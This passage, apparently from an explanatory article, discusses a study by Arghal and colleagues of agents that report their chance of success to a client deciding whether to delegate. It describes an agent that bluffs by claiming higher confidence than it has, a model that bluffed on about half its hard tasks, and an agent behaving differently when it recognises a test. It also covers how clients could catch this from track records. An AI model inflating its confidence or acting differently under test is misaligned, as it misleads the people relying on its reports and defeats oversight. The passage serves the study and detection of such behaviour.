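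This works in a game with only two kinds of task, but it can fail when tasks vary more. An agent with a 50% chance of success would get nothing if it reported that honestly and the client did the task itself. If it claimed slightly more than 60%, it would get the job and expect to earn about 0.05 after the penalty. Arghal and colleagues note earlier research which found that scoring rules can stop producing honest reports when the forecaster has a stake in the decision or when the decision affects the outcome. A client can reduce the problem by delegating a few low-confidence tasks at random, which lets it score reports it would otherwise never test, but it will have to accept more failures.

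Arghal and colleagues' game has only two rounds, with the second standing in for the whole future. Even when the second round had 95% of the weight, the model still bluffed on about half of its hard tasks. But the client in the game sees at most one result before the last round, while a real client can compare a hundred reports with what happened. An honest agent that claims 85% each time should fail about 15 of 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. The bluffing agent with mostly easy tasks would fail about 24, which would look suspicious. The one with mostly hard tasks would fail about 64, and the client would notice long before the hundredth task. Such a record should come from real work where possible because, as Kaplan warns, an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.
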